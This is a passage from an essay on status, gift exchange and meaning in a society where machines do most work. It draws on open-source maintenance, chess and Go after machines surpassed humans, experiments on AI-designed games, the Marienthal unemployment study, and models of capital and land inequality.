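Dave Paola, a programmer who was reading Raymond's work, offered a more hopeful view in *What happens to a gift economy when the gift gets cheap?* (Paola, 2026). A code library that once took him a week now takes an afternoon, so people can no longer infer much about him when he gives it away. But he hypothesized that the gift culture would survive, and that people would instead earn esteem by knowing which of ten generated versions is the right one, or by promising to keep a program working next year.

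There are some signs of it. Ruiz still wants outsiders' reports, discussion and "care." GitHub has said it wants to give more recognition to people who sort issues or improve documentation, and cites WordPress, which already credits writing and testing. Two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed by Afroz and colleagues would probably ask contributors to show that they understand their own changes before accepting them.

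Maintaining software has always been a hard way to become famous. Lerner and Tirole expected documentation and technical support to attract fewer volunteers than clever programming, because they do less to show off talent to other programmers. Supporters of the programming language Perl once set up an institute partly to get the less glamorous jobs done. It failed, though Lerner and Tirole thought the personalities involved may have been to blame. AI may make upkeep more valuable without making it more visible, since users don't see the bad ideas that a maintainer turned down.

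Judgment also takes practice. Ruiz learned how to design a feature when other people rejected his first attempt. If projects stop accepting beginners' code, they will need another way to train people whose judgment they can trust, perhaps by having them test software or investigate bug reports. The closed projects still allow this kind of work, but no one knows yet whether it produces maintainers.

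Human judgment may not stay scarce for long either. The AI reports that reached curl went from mostly worthless to mostly useful within months, as AI tools became much better at judging whether a security flaw was real. In a post-labor society, machines would do nearly all the upkeep too. Esteem for judgment and upkeep could help programmers through the next few years, but it can't last if it depends on machines doing both badly.

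Paola also argued that Raymond's hackers could give their work away because they had jobs and free time. In the 1990s, people who could write good software usually had a comfortable income as well, but AI could make code abundant while its authors lose their income. Paola expected these authors to sell their work or take orders, and to give less away.

The old survey partly supports him. Most of the developers worked in computing or were students, and those with an employer's support gave 50% more hours than the rest. But volunteers still gave about 12 hours a week, and the survey did not cover people who had lost their livelihoods. If the imaginary town guaranteed everyone an income, its programmers could give away their work without needing to earn money from it. Its maintainers would also be under less financial pressure, but they would have no more hours to read everyone else's contributions.

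## What would people compete over once machines outperform them?

Chess players have had much longer than programmers to get used to machines that outperform them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years no human could expect to win a match against the best programs. Anyone with a phone can now use a program that plays better than the world champion.

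People kept playing chess after machines surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest chess site, grew from 100 million members to 250 million in a little over three years, according to the company's announcement, *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). Most of those accounts are idle on any given day, so daily use is a better guide. *The Board Report* (2026), the company's quarterly summary, gives an average of 9.7 million daily users in early 2026, nearly 18 percent more than a year before. It also reports that readership of the company's chess news was down in January and March, and that its social media posts reached fewer people, partly because it had moved its event coverage elsewhere.

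These figures show that millions of people will go on playing a game they can never play as well as a machine. Streaming and television also brought in players, so the figures don't establish that machines helped chess.

### A title worth more than the prize

The world championship match that began in Geneva in November 2026 is between Gukesh Dommaraju of India and Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, both aged 20. FIDE, the international chess federation, required a prize fund of at least $2.5 million. According to World Chess, each player receives $200,000 for every classical (slow) game he wins, and the two divide the rest equally. A player who wins $w$ games and loses $l$ therefore gets

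$$200{,}000\,w + \frac{2{,}500{,}000 - 200{,}000\,(w+l)}{2} = 1{,}250{,}000 + 100{,}000\,(w-l).$$

A player who wins the match by a single game earns $1.35 million and his opponent earns $1.15 million, but only one of them can be champion.

Machines are now part of how people watch chess. The official world championship broadcast includes an AI move predictor and running estimates of each player's chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Viewers who could never spot a grandmaster's mistake themselves can now see it on the screen before the opponent replies.

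The players themselves must not use machines, so someone has to enforce the ban. Chess.com's summary for the quarter lists 40 titled players under "Fair Play", including two grandmasters. It presumably closed their accounts. A human contest can survive machines that play better if people agree to exclude them and can catch cheats.

### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest Go players, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated." He had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. But his explanation makes sense for someone who wanted to be the best player, human or machine, because he would still know that machines were better even if tournaments excluded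 them.

Champions respond differently to losing to a machine, and Kasparov kept competing for almost eight years after his defeat. People who never expected to be the best have less to lose. One Chess.com member, about to turn 85, wrote to the company of being "still passionate after all these years about the game." The company chose which letters to print, but the daily figures suggest there are many players like this one.

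### Credit in mathematics

Mathematicians cannot protect their competition from machines the way chess players do. Two people can always start a new game of chess, however many games machines have won, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once, and in 2026 AI proved several famous conjectures. A human who later finds another proof may do something beautiful, but the main credit will already have gone to the first proof.

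The mathematician William Thurston saw a human version of this. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he recalled proving so many theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that people advised one another to stay out of the subject. Within a few years most had left, although he thought much remained to be done. He concluded that his colleagues had wanted to understand the subject more than to have a list of answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas and leaving room for others, and many joined in.

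If Thurston was right about what motivates mathematicians, an AI proof they can learn from would end the race to prove the theorem but still leave them much of the pleasure. AI threatens credit more than pleasure. Mathematicians could give more credit for good questions and clear explanations, but AI can already explain proofs, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't ask good questions too. Amateurs might hardly notice the difference, but a young mathematician who hoped to be remembered for a theorem would have a problem much like Lee's.

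### Goods with a person behind them

In MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas considers what would remain scarce if machines could make almost everything. He writes that people knew who had woven their shirts and baked their bread before factories separated products from their makers. As everything else becomes cheap, Imas expects demand to move back toward goods and services that people value for the person who makes or provides them. He bases this partly on status. People want things that others also want and cannot all have, so when machines make one luxury common, people compete over something else.

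Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which could easily automate coffee making. The company tried using more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. This is only modest support for Imas's argument, because it is one company's account of its own strategy and a machine could have provided the ceramic cups and the seats.

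Survey evidence appears to support his view. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for work by AI, though saying so did not require them to spend any money.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, measured how much people would pay for computer games improved with or without human guidance. Participants each improved plain games, such as a version of Pong, by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. For comparison, an AI wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent without human help. Buyers then stated the most they would pay to play an improved game instead of the plain one, and they had to pay real money if a randomly drawn price was lower.

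Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI and 37 cents for games designed by people. Professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than people's games when buyers did not know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did. That difference could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either.

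This surprised the designers. Before watching the AI work, amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and professionals by 17 cents, but they changed their minds as soon as they read its idea for a game.

This result is a serious problem for the belief that a "made by a human" label will protect creative jobs, but less of one for the town's choir. The buyers didn't know the designers and played each game for about a minute, and even the human designers had left the coding to AI. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that buyers might care more if they knew the maker, and that their results may not apply to markets with stars, such as music. Chess fans, for example, follow a particular champion, and a "made by a human" label doesn't identify the person who made something.

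Art is a more encouraging case, because several experiments have found that people like a painting less when told that AI made it. But outside experiments there is often no reliable label, so people can give a machine's work the esteem they meant for a person's. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 percent, when guessing would give 50. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite. Even among those who most disliked AI art, at least a third chose as their favorite an AI picture that they thought a human had made. The data don't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or thought so because they liked it.

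A famous name can also attract money when a machine did much of the work. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes an auction of AI art that raised $728,784. One work by Refik Anadol, who had already exhibited at major international events, brought in 38 percent of that. This kind of prestige belongs to a few people who were already well known.

### Could a taste for human work keep wages up?

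If people did prefer human performers and makers, the effect on incomes could be surprisingly large. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) illustrates this with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

$$u(K,L) = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}).$$

Here $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods and $L$ the quantity of human services. Both terms level off as the person gets more of each, the first at 10 and the second at only 1, so this person can live well without human services. But the number of machines can grow, while the number of human hours stays about the same.

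Prices depend on how much people value one more unit, which is $10e^{-K}$ for machine goods and $e^{-L}$ for human services. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives spending. With $L$ fixed at 1, labor's share of spending changes like this:

| Machine goods per person ($K$) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

At $K=10$, people have nearly all the machine goods they could want and spend almost everything on the little that humans provide. Everyone with a job would be a singer, an athlete or something similar.

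The essay then argues that this probably won't happen. Human services would be scarce, but so would natural beaches, historical objects and clear flight paths for private jets. Lawsuits and marketing could absorb unlimited machine effort because each side wants to outdo the other. People also have limited time, so they might skip even a free concert if machine entertainment would give them a better evening.

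The remaining objection is that inventors keep adding new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on songs. The prediction would have been wrong because people later invented other things to buy, such as cars and phones. Likewise, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies invented new drinks.

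I find the point about time more convincing than the one about soda. People may want others to know them and remember their birthday, which they don't need from a drink. The essay concedes that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots. But a strong preference for humans in a few areas would not support everyone. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up about 1.1 percent of the American economy, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

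The argument is about labor's share of income, so wages could still rise even if that share fell toward zero. Social standing depends even less on that share, since a chess club, for example, can give its members plenty to compete for without paying any of them.

### Buying other people's time

A desire for status might bring work back even if machines gave everyone everything else. Suppose each household has a machine that can make any product and provide almost any service for free. Expensive sneakers would impress nobody, because anyone could copy them. But everyone would still have only 24 hours in a day, so people who wanted to show off might look for things that had taken someone else's time, such as a hand-sewn dress. The person sewing it would want something in return, and free machine goods would be no use as payment. The buyer would have to offer their own time, directly or through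 money, and a labor market would return.

This is a good reason to doubt that the desire for paid human service would disappear, but it doesn't show that most people would find work. Some people's time would be in much greater demand than others', and a rich family could show off its house on the headland instead of hiring people. Forethought notes that rich people can also compete by owning sports teams or newspapers, or by having the largest fortune. None of these requires much labor. People would also have to be able to tell that the dress was handmade, and machines can imitate small imperfections.

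This kind of work also has an unattractive side. If employers hire people to show that they can, many of the new jobs could resemble that of the servant who leaped along the row of pigs for the Enga leader Lambu. A guaranteed income would at least let people refuse such jobs.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) divide tasks by whether they can be measured, because machines can learn any task with a clear metric. They expect people to direct machines, check their output and accept liability for it, or to create things valued for status, human connection and coordination.

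Chess fits this scheme badly. Ratings measure chess skill more precisely than most employers can measure performance, and machines play far better than humans, yet sponsors still pay human champions. A metric helps predict which tasks machines will take over, but not which ones people would still like to see a human do.

### Fans are not exchange partners

So far the prestige in these examples has come mostly through markets. The software company Salesforce is paying $9 million to sponsor a three-year championship project, according to an interview published by ChessBase India. The investment firm CVC agreed in 2026 to buy into Chess.com. Fans admire the champion freely, so this is still prestige, but it creates none of the ties that gifts do. A kula partner had to feed and protect his visitor, whereas a fan in Chennai owes Gukesh nothing, and Gukesh could not repay all his fans.

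Lichess, a free chess site, relies on gifts of time and money from volunteers and donors. In December 2025 it received about $80,000 in donations, a record. That is about 3 percent of the prize fund for one championship match, but it helps sustain a site where anyone can play. A post-labor town might work similarly, with sponsors paying for its stars and volunteers running its clubs.

The difference matters because attention is limited. Machines can produce more songs, but they can't give people more hours to listen to one another. If the town has 1,000 residents and each spends two hours a day watching or listening to someone else, the total is 2,000 hours a day. If ten stars receive 80 percent of that time, the other 990 residents share 400 hours, or about 24 minutes each.

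In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns thinks having many separate contests would help up to a point, because people mostly envy others in their own field. A chef is unlikely to envy a senator. The internet allowed small groups of enthusiasts to find one another, and AI could make it cheap to produce things for them. But Willemyns expects each field to have its own stars, since the best fountain pen reviewer has no reason to share an audience with the tenth best. More fields would create more winners, but competition within each field would not become less harsh.

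Chess sites partly solve this by matching people with opponents of about their own strength. A beginner can expect to win roughly half the time, just as a grandmaster can. Ratings show everyone exactly where they rank, but they also let the site arrange fair games. Matching works for chess players because they need only an opponent, but it does much less for singers who want an audience.

### If the audience prefers machines

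Audiences may not stay loyal to humans. If AI performers drew three-quarters of the town's attention, only 500 of its 2,000 hours would be left for people. If the same ten stars took 80 percent of that, everyone else would get about six minutes each a day. Chess suggests this won't happen everywhere, but the computer games suggest it could happen wherever people care about the product and not who made it.

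Many people would still enjoy making things. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 87.5 percent of the designers enjoyed the work at least moderately. Watching an AI design a game made them slightly less proud of their own later games but had no clear effect on their enjoyment. They also wanted others to see their games, and 81 percent were willing to pay to have one posted on a public website.

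When performers are willing to pay for an audience, few can make money selling tickets. Residents might exchange attention instead. One family might go to a neighbor's play because the neighbor had come to their concert. This would be gift exchange in the ordinary sense, and it would spread attention more evenly than a market for stars. But performers would want to know whether their guests had enjoyed the evening or were only returning a visit.

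## Can esteem from other people replace work as a source of meaning?

A plumber who does good work can earn the respect of customers who don't especially like him. If machines did the plumbing, he might have to rely on being liked or on coming from the right family. Collier warns about this change in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, a 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*.

Collier thinks people need a place in society and the respect of their peers to live meaningful lives, but they don't need work, since most people in history managed without careers or self-fulfillment. Modern work lets adults earn respect, even from strangers, through skill and contribution. When respect comes from belonging to a group instead, one member's behavior reflects on all the others, so members have reason to watch one another and to be careful about whom they let in. Collier therefore expects a society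 built on relationships to be closed and conformist, even if it feels warm to its members.

The closed circles of Enga leaders fit this account, but Collier's own examples are courtiers, rich American women and working-class Bostonians.

### A duke at Versailles

The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, never had to earn a living. According to Collier, his memoirs show that he spent much of his life on disputes over which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. He despised the king, partly for raising his illegitimate children above other nobles and partly for letting talented commoners govern. Courtiers went to the theater to see who else was there and whether anyone's clothes hinted at support for a faction. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon, but her memoirs describe much the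 same life at the Russian court, where people worried constantly about who might offend the empress.

Wealth did not calm these quarrels because precedence is a positional good, and only one duke can go through the door first. But the memoirs come from people who chose to be at court, and Saint-Simon was unusually disappointed. Courtiers also had practical reasons to care about rank, since favor at court could bring land or a lucrative post. In *The Court Society*, the sociologist Norbert Elias interpreted the etiquette as part of a long process in which a warrior nobility learned self-control. Collier accepts Elias's point that idleness alone did not produce Versailles, because the courtiers were born into centuries-old ranks.

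Versailles therefore shows the danger of depending on a single patron more than the danger of not working. The imaginary town could resemble it if one family owned the machines and decided who got the house on the headland. If everyone had a right to the same income, residents would gain much less from flattery.

### The opera board

*Women of the Upper Class* (Ostrander, 1984) reports interviews with rich women in a Midwestern American city about their lives as wives, mothers, club members and volunteers. Only one of them had a job. According to Collier, volunteering took up most of their time. They sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony and hospitals, where they mainly asked other rich people for money. About a third disliked this work but felt they had to do it. Few cared much whether it achieved anything, and one said with some embarrassment, "It's that illusion of being useful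 that's satisfying."

The women also guarded their position. Many did not want paid staff or clients to have much say in how the charities were run. They all belonged to the same exclusive clubs, and one who had married into a leading local family twenty years earlier still called herself an outsider. Most of them enjoyed their lives, which Collier considers small but not bad.

Ostrander set out to study the upper class, so her sample would probably not have included a woman who had left upper-class circles for a career. Sex as well as money affected how her subjects lived. Ostrander concluded that most of the women were subservient to their husbands and to the duty of raising children, and some valued volunteering because it gave them responsibility they were not qualified to hold in a paid profession. People with other options might have used the same leisure differently.

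Their indifference to results is harder to explain away. Like Hardy's students, who gave to funds that no longer needed the money, they may have cared more about being seen to give than about what their gifts achieved.

### Men who rarely talked about their jobs

The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958 and described its Italian-American residents in *The Urban Villagers* (1962). Most of the men had insecure, low-skilled jobs that they thought little about. They spent their evenings with siblings, cousins, in-laws and a few childhood friends, and a man could gain more standing in this group by talking well than by anything he did at work.

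Collier emphasizes the drawbacks of this closeness. Other children might bully a boy for doing well at school or wanting an office job. Adults distrusted anyone who tried to lead, much as the Ju/'hoansi did. When the city decided to demolish the neighborhood, residents wanted to stay but repeatedly failed to organize against the plan.

Gans could observe only the people who had stayed. Those who wanted office jobs and suburban houses had already moved out, which made the West End look more uniform. But their departure is also evidence for Collier, because their old friendships ended after they left. One family that had moved to a slightly better-off town said people no longer visited because "they think we're rich."

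*The Old Neighborhood*, a review in Commentary, describes Gans's book as both a study of the community and a critique of the demolition program. Gans had reason to make the West End look good, so his account of its conformity is more believable than the same account from a critic of the neighborhood.

Gans thought the West End residents' distrust of outsiders was mostly a sensible response to poverty, exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians. He saw it weakening as conditions improved, and girls already had more freedom than their mothers to go where they liked and choose whom to marry. This is encouraging for a society where everyone has a secure income. But one of the changes was that women could now work outside the home, and without jobs, an equal payment funded by the machines' output would have to give them the same independence.

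Workplaces can also be closed and unfair, and employers decide who gets the chance to earn respect through a job. Collier cites *Working*, the broadcaster Studs Terkel's interviews with people in Chicago in the early 1970s. One Black assembly-line worker was earning a degree to get white-collar jobs he was already qualified to do, and people from farm laborers to advertising executives complained of being treated like robots.

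### When the factory closed

Saint-Simon never expected to have a job, so he could not miss one. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied people who had lost their jobs, in an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. The village had 1,486 inhabitants, and 367 of its 478 families lived entirely on unemployment relief, according to a summary by Beaumont (1934).

Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days there between December 1931 and May 1932. They kept a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, and had 80 people write down how they had spent a day. To be useful and win trust, they distributed clothes, arranged free medical consultations and taught dressmaking.

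People had much more time but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49 percent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had added books and stopped charging for loans. Political parties and social clubs lost members even after cutting their fees for the unemployed. The club figures start in 1927, so some of that decline may have come before the closure. But a cremation society grew by 19 percent, because a small contribution spared the family a large funeral bill.

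The researchers watched the main street from a hidden spot at a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with five of 32 women. The men's accounts of their days were full of gaps. One 33-year-old man's only description of a late-morning hour was "in the meantime midday comes around."

The women still had a household to run, so the researchers called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed." Yet nearly all of them wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night after their shifts. They missed the wages, and many also missed being around other people. This is a problem for the idea that care could replace jobs as a source of esteem. These women were busy and useful all day, but hardly anyone outside the family saw what they did.

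The study is famous for its account of apathy, but the researchers classed few families as apathetic. These are their estimates for the whole village, with incomes adjusted for the size of the family:

| Attitude | Share of families | Monthly income per adult equivalent (schillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still active and making plans | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned: home in order, but no plans | 70% | 30 |
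| In despair | 2% | 25 |
| Apathetic: home and children neglected | 5% | 19 |

Most people had lowered their expectations but were still coping. Sixty people had emigrated since 1930, most of them under forty, so the village had probably lost some of its more energetic residents. The table also shows that attitudes worsened as income fell, so poverty accounts for part of the damage.

Families with similar incomes could cope very differently, though. Two of the families that Jahoda and colleagues described each had two children, a garden plot and about one schilling a day per adult equivalent. In one, the husband held an unpaid political post, people came to him for advice, and he found life bearable. In the other, the husband had sent 130 job applications without getting a reply. He spent half the day in bed, hardly saw anyone, and hoped that everything would collapse. The first man's post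 may have protected him, or he may have kept it because he was more resilient to begin with. Either way, people needed him even though he earned no wage.

The relief system made it risky to earn anything on the side, because officials could stop a man's payments if he took casual work, and neighbors reported one another. Reports rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of those 28 were unfounded. A post-labor town would have no reason to punish people for making themselves useful.

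Clavey (2019) connects the study to debates among Austrian Marxists about the future of the working class. Researchers with that interest might have paid special attention to political passivity, but the library and club records do not depend on their impressions. Jahoda strongly opposed the new authoritarian government, but when she went back in late 1933, she supported its work program because she believed only work could overcome the villagers' resignation.

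### What would it take to make people quit?

The people of Marienthal lost their wages and their jobs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each loss mattered. Jacobs (2026) tried to separate the two in *What is Work For?* by asking workers how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. The survey covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026.

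Let $M$ be a worker's pay, $N_W$ the value of the job apart from pay, $N_{NW}$ the value of life without the job apart from income, and $\alpha$ the value to that person of one more unit of money. The smallest guaranteed income for which the worker would quit is

$$T^* = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week. If they would turn down $1,200 a week to quit, the job is worth at least $200 a week to them on top of the pay. If they would accept $800 a week to quit, they prefer life without the job enough to give up $200 a week.

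The offers began at 60 percent of current pay and rose to 120 percent. A slight majority of workers would leave for 80 percent, and about three-quarters would leave for 100 percent. Twenty percent turned down even 120 percent, and this share was about the same among workers with low incomes (21 percent) and high incomes (22 percent).

Jacobs emphasizes the rewards of work that money doesn't replace, and these seem to be large for the fifth who refused every offer. But by the paper's own formula, most workers expected to be better off without their jobs, even with less money. They didn't necessarily dislike their work, since 81 percent of respondents said they were satisfied with their jobs, but they may have liked the idea of free time more.

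Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most in a job:

| Valued most | Share of classified workers | Refused even 120% of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 17% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% |

The resulting figure of about three-quarters overstates how many workers cared most about something other than pay. Almost a third of them gave two or three kinds of reward the same top score. Jacobs put each of these people in the group for whichever of their tied rewards the fewest workers had rated that highly, so many who cared just as much about pay were counted in another group.

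Among people who accepted an offer of money to quit their jobs, those who valued status most would quit for the least, typically 60 percent of their pay. But 55 percent of the status group said that if they lost their job and received a basic income, they would look for other work or start a business. The income would support them while they tried again to succeed, but that plan would fail in a society where machines did the other jobs too.

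All of these answers were hypothetical. Respondents also imagined leaving one job while everyone around them went on working, so they could expect to keep their working friends and go back if they got bored. The Indian sample was mostly urban and well educated, and its refusal rate of nearly 29 percent raised the overall figure.

The Covid closures came closer to a real test. Collier cites the anthropologist Claudia Strauss, who looked at what workers said about returning after lockdowns. Most were overwhelmingly relieved to return, although they had enjoyed shorter hours and time with their families. A Las Vegas bartender wanted to feel useful and did not want "free money for no work." But lockdowns had also closed the clubs, choirs and cafés where people might have found company, so some of that relief may have had little to do with work.

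### Respect for unpaid work

Collier contrasts respect for what people do with respect for whom they know. But people can also earn respect for things they do without pay. Wikipedia editors thank people they know only by pseudonym, and a chess player can gain a high rating without the right family or contacts. Ostrander's women also did unpaid work, but they got their board seats through wealth and contacts, and hardly anyone checked the results.

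Many people say they would volunteer or care for someone if they lost their job and received a basic income, including 57 percent of the workers in Jacobs's purpose group and 46 percent of those who cared most about pay. They might find less to do than they expect if machines also ran the food bank and looked after the sick. Craft would be easier to keep, because a person can enjoy making a chair that nobody needs, but it would earn the maker esteem only if other people took an interest in chairs.

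Care could earn more esteem if it took place where others could see it. About fifty women in Marienthal attended a dressmaking course, which was so popular that the researchers extended it. The women could practice sewing at home, but the course also got them out of the house and gave them company.

### If nobody had a job

Every group in these studies lived among people who worked. Servants ran Versailles, and nearly all of Ostrander's women had husbands with jobs. The women felt they had to justify their privileges by giving something back. Alexis de Tocqueville noticed a similar pressure in the nineteenth-century United States, where a rich man who lived only for pleasure risked a bad reputation. If nobody worked, idleness would be less shameful, but people might also feel less pressure to do anything for others.

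They could also lose a source of equality. Tocqueville observed that American servants did not feel degraded by taking wages, because the president took a salary too. Collier thinks living in a commercial society helps explain why Ostrander's women were so much nicer than the courtiers. Without the shared experience of earning a living, the old distinctions of family might matter more.

Norms about work can change. Collier notes that before industrialization few people thought of work as dignified or meaningful in itself, so a later generation might stop seeing it that way too. Marienthal gives some idea of how people adjust when nearly everyone around them is out of work. The village theater club put on only four productions in 1929, when people were panicking, but ten in 1930, though its manager said the actors no longer had their old enthusiasm. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that unemployed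 people would despair sooner if their neighbors still had jobs.

But the norm had not disappeared after two years. When asked for their occupation, about half the men wrote "unemployed." Young people who had never had a steady job seemed just as bound by it. When the researchers held an essay competition on "How I see my future," only 15 entered. The five apprentices among them described definite plans, while the others hoped for socialism or a better world but had no plans of their own. They had grown up expecting to work, in a country where that was still how people became adults. Children who grew up without that expectation might be less troubled if they had another way to become adults.

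Collier's last argument concerns friendship. Adam Smith and other thinkers of the Scottish Enlightenment believed that people who could support themselves were free to choose friends they liked, rather than friends who could offer protection or favors. A guaranteed income should have the same effect. Collier replies that people who rely on their friends for their whole sense of who they are would still depend on them. This seems right for anyone with only one circle of friends. A West Ender who fell out with his cousins could still go to work on Monday and talk to someone else. Someone dropped by the town's choir would need to find another group willing to take in a newcomer.

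## Who would feed people who have nothing to give back?

A singer dropped from the choir still needs to eat. So far, everyone in the imaginary town has had a secure income from the machines, but automation doesn't guarantee one. Unless the law intervenes, whoever owns the machines, the land under them and the energy they use decides who gets the output and who has anything to give.

### Who could afford to be generous?

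People who own no machines can still sell their work today. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains why this has kept wages up. A worker can use only so many hammers, so the more hammers there are, the more valuable each worker becomes. Wages therefore tend to rise as owners build up capital (machines, buildings and other productive things). Once machines can do everything a worker can, this no longer happens, and nearly all income goes to the owners.

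In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the public stocks held by households, while the bottom half owned 1 percent. If dividends from those stocks were everyone's only income, the average household in the top group would receive 2,700 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. Households with small holdings might still be comfortable, because if average income rose to a hundred times today's, a household with a fiftieth of the average would have twice today's average. But the 42 percent of Americans who owned no stocks in 2022 would get nothing.

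Trammell expects inequality to keep growing without a steep tax on capital, assuming the rich "do not become unprecedentedly philanthropic." A society that lived on gifts would need that level of philanthropy. Prestige might encourage owners to give, but the generous ones would end up with less wealth than those who gave less.

Suppose Vera and Karl each own machines worth 100 that earn 20 percent a year. Vera gives away half her earnings, Karl gives away a tenth, and both reinvest the rest. After 25 years Vera gives 108 a year, while Karl gives 125 and owns nearly six times as much as she does. Hardy's students honored the giver who had made the greater sacrifice, but they could see how much each player had started with. People who looked only at the size of the gift would honor Karl.

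Giving away the machines themselves would be harder to recover from. A potlatch host who had given away everything in his house still had his fishing grounds and could expect return gifts. Trammell thinks a family that spent its fortune after full automation could essentially never rebuild it.

Households might start competing for wealth before automation arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all human labor and each household receives a share of the AI's earnings proportional to $k^\lambda$, where $k$ is the household's wealth. If $\lambda=0$, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each one an AI worker. If $\lambda=1$, a household that is ten times as rich gets ten times as much, and if $\lambda=2$, it gets a hundred times as much.

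When $\lambda$ is above zero, everyone saves more to get ahead, but because the total is fixed, they consume less for no relative gain. This resembles the escalation of gifts in Guizhou, except that families in the model compete by keeping their wealth. The model assumes a rule for dividing the earnings, so we can't use it to predict which rule a real society would adopt.

### Cheap dinners and expensive land

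Even if production cost almost nothing, people would still have to pay for whatever stayed scarce. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, modeled an economy with machine-made goods, a fixed supply of something such as land, and a basic resource that people can consume directly or use to make the machine goods. Let $M$ be the total amount of that resource, $E$ the amount spent on machine goods, and $\beta/\gamma$ how much people value land relative to the basic resource. The total rent on land is

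$$R = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}(M-E).$$

Suppose $M=100$, $\beta=\gamma$, and people spend 40 on machine goods, so that land earns 60. The cost of making those goods then falls by half. What happens to rent depends on how much more people buy:

| Quantity bought, compared with before | Spending on machine goods | Rent on land |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30 | 70 |
| 2 times | 40 | 60 |
| 3 times | 60 | 40 |

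Cheaper food would probably be closer to the first row, because people wouldn't want to eat three times as much. They would spend what they saved on land and other things, and land would become more expensive. Entertainment or medical care might be closer to the last row.

Song also worked out who gets the land. Once people's spending on machine goods is settled, and if they all value land equally, each person's share of the land is a weighted average of two numbers: their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. Suppose the two count equally and the town pays each of its 1,000 residents the same income, but one resident owns all the land. That resident will enjoy

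$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac12\cdot 1 = 50.05\%$$

of it. Each of the others will get about 0.05 percent, half of an equal share. Imas expects people to compete over scarce things as everything else becomes cheap, and on Song's account the existing owners would start that competition far ahead.

The rent that owners of computing power collect can shrink almost to zero if better technology keeps getting more out of the same chips, but it lasts if there is a hard limit on how much the chips can do and demand keeps reaching it. Song tested the model with simulations rather than data from real economies, and left out new construction, which could make housing less scarce than land.

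Trammell doubts that taxes on land and other natural resources could stop inequality from growing, because these resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. But feeding everyone is a much smaller task. If average income were ten times today's, 5 percent of it, divided equally, would give each person half of today's average. Owners also can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, whereas they can build their next machines in another country. If machines earned 100 percent a year, an owner with equal investments in two countries could have twice as much in the low-tax one within a year.

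### A favor or a right?

Mauss wrote that a gift still lowers the person who accepts it without returning it, especially if that person never meant to return it. He wanted to end the harm that rich almsgivers did without noticing. He approved of social insurance because he saw it as payment of a debt to workers, whose wages had not fully repaid them for the lives and labor they had given to their employers and the community. On this view, a pension is a return gift, so a retired worker can take it without shame.

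This reasoning doesn't cover someone who has never had a job. Mauss himself insisted that "the individual must work" and thought too much generosity would harm both the individual and society. A post-labor town would need another reason for owing its residents a living.

Mauss noticed that societies give heirs only limited rights to the work of authors and inventors, because people like to think of that work as partly the product of everyone's mind. The same could be said of machines that depend on centuries of other people's discoveries. A resident with nothing to give back could then claim part of the machines' output as an heir, without having to feel like a guest.

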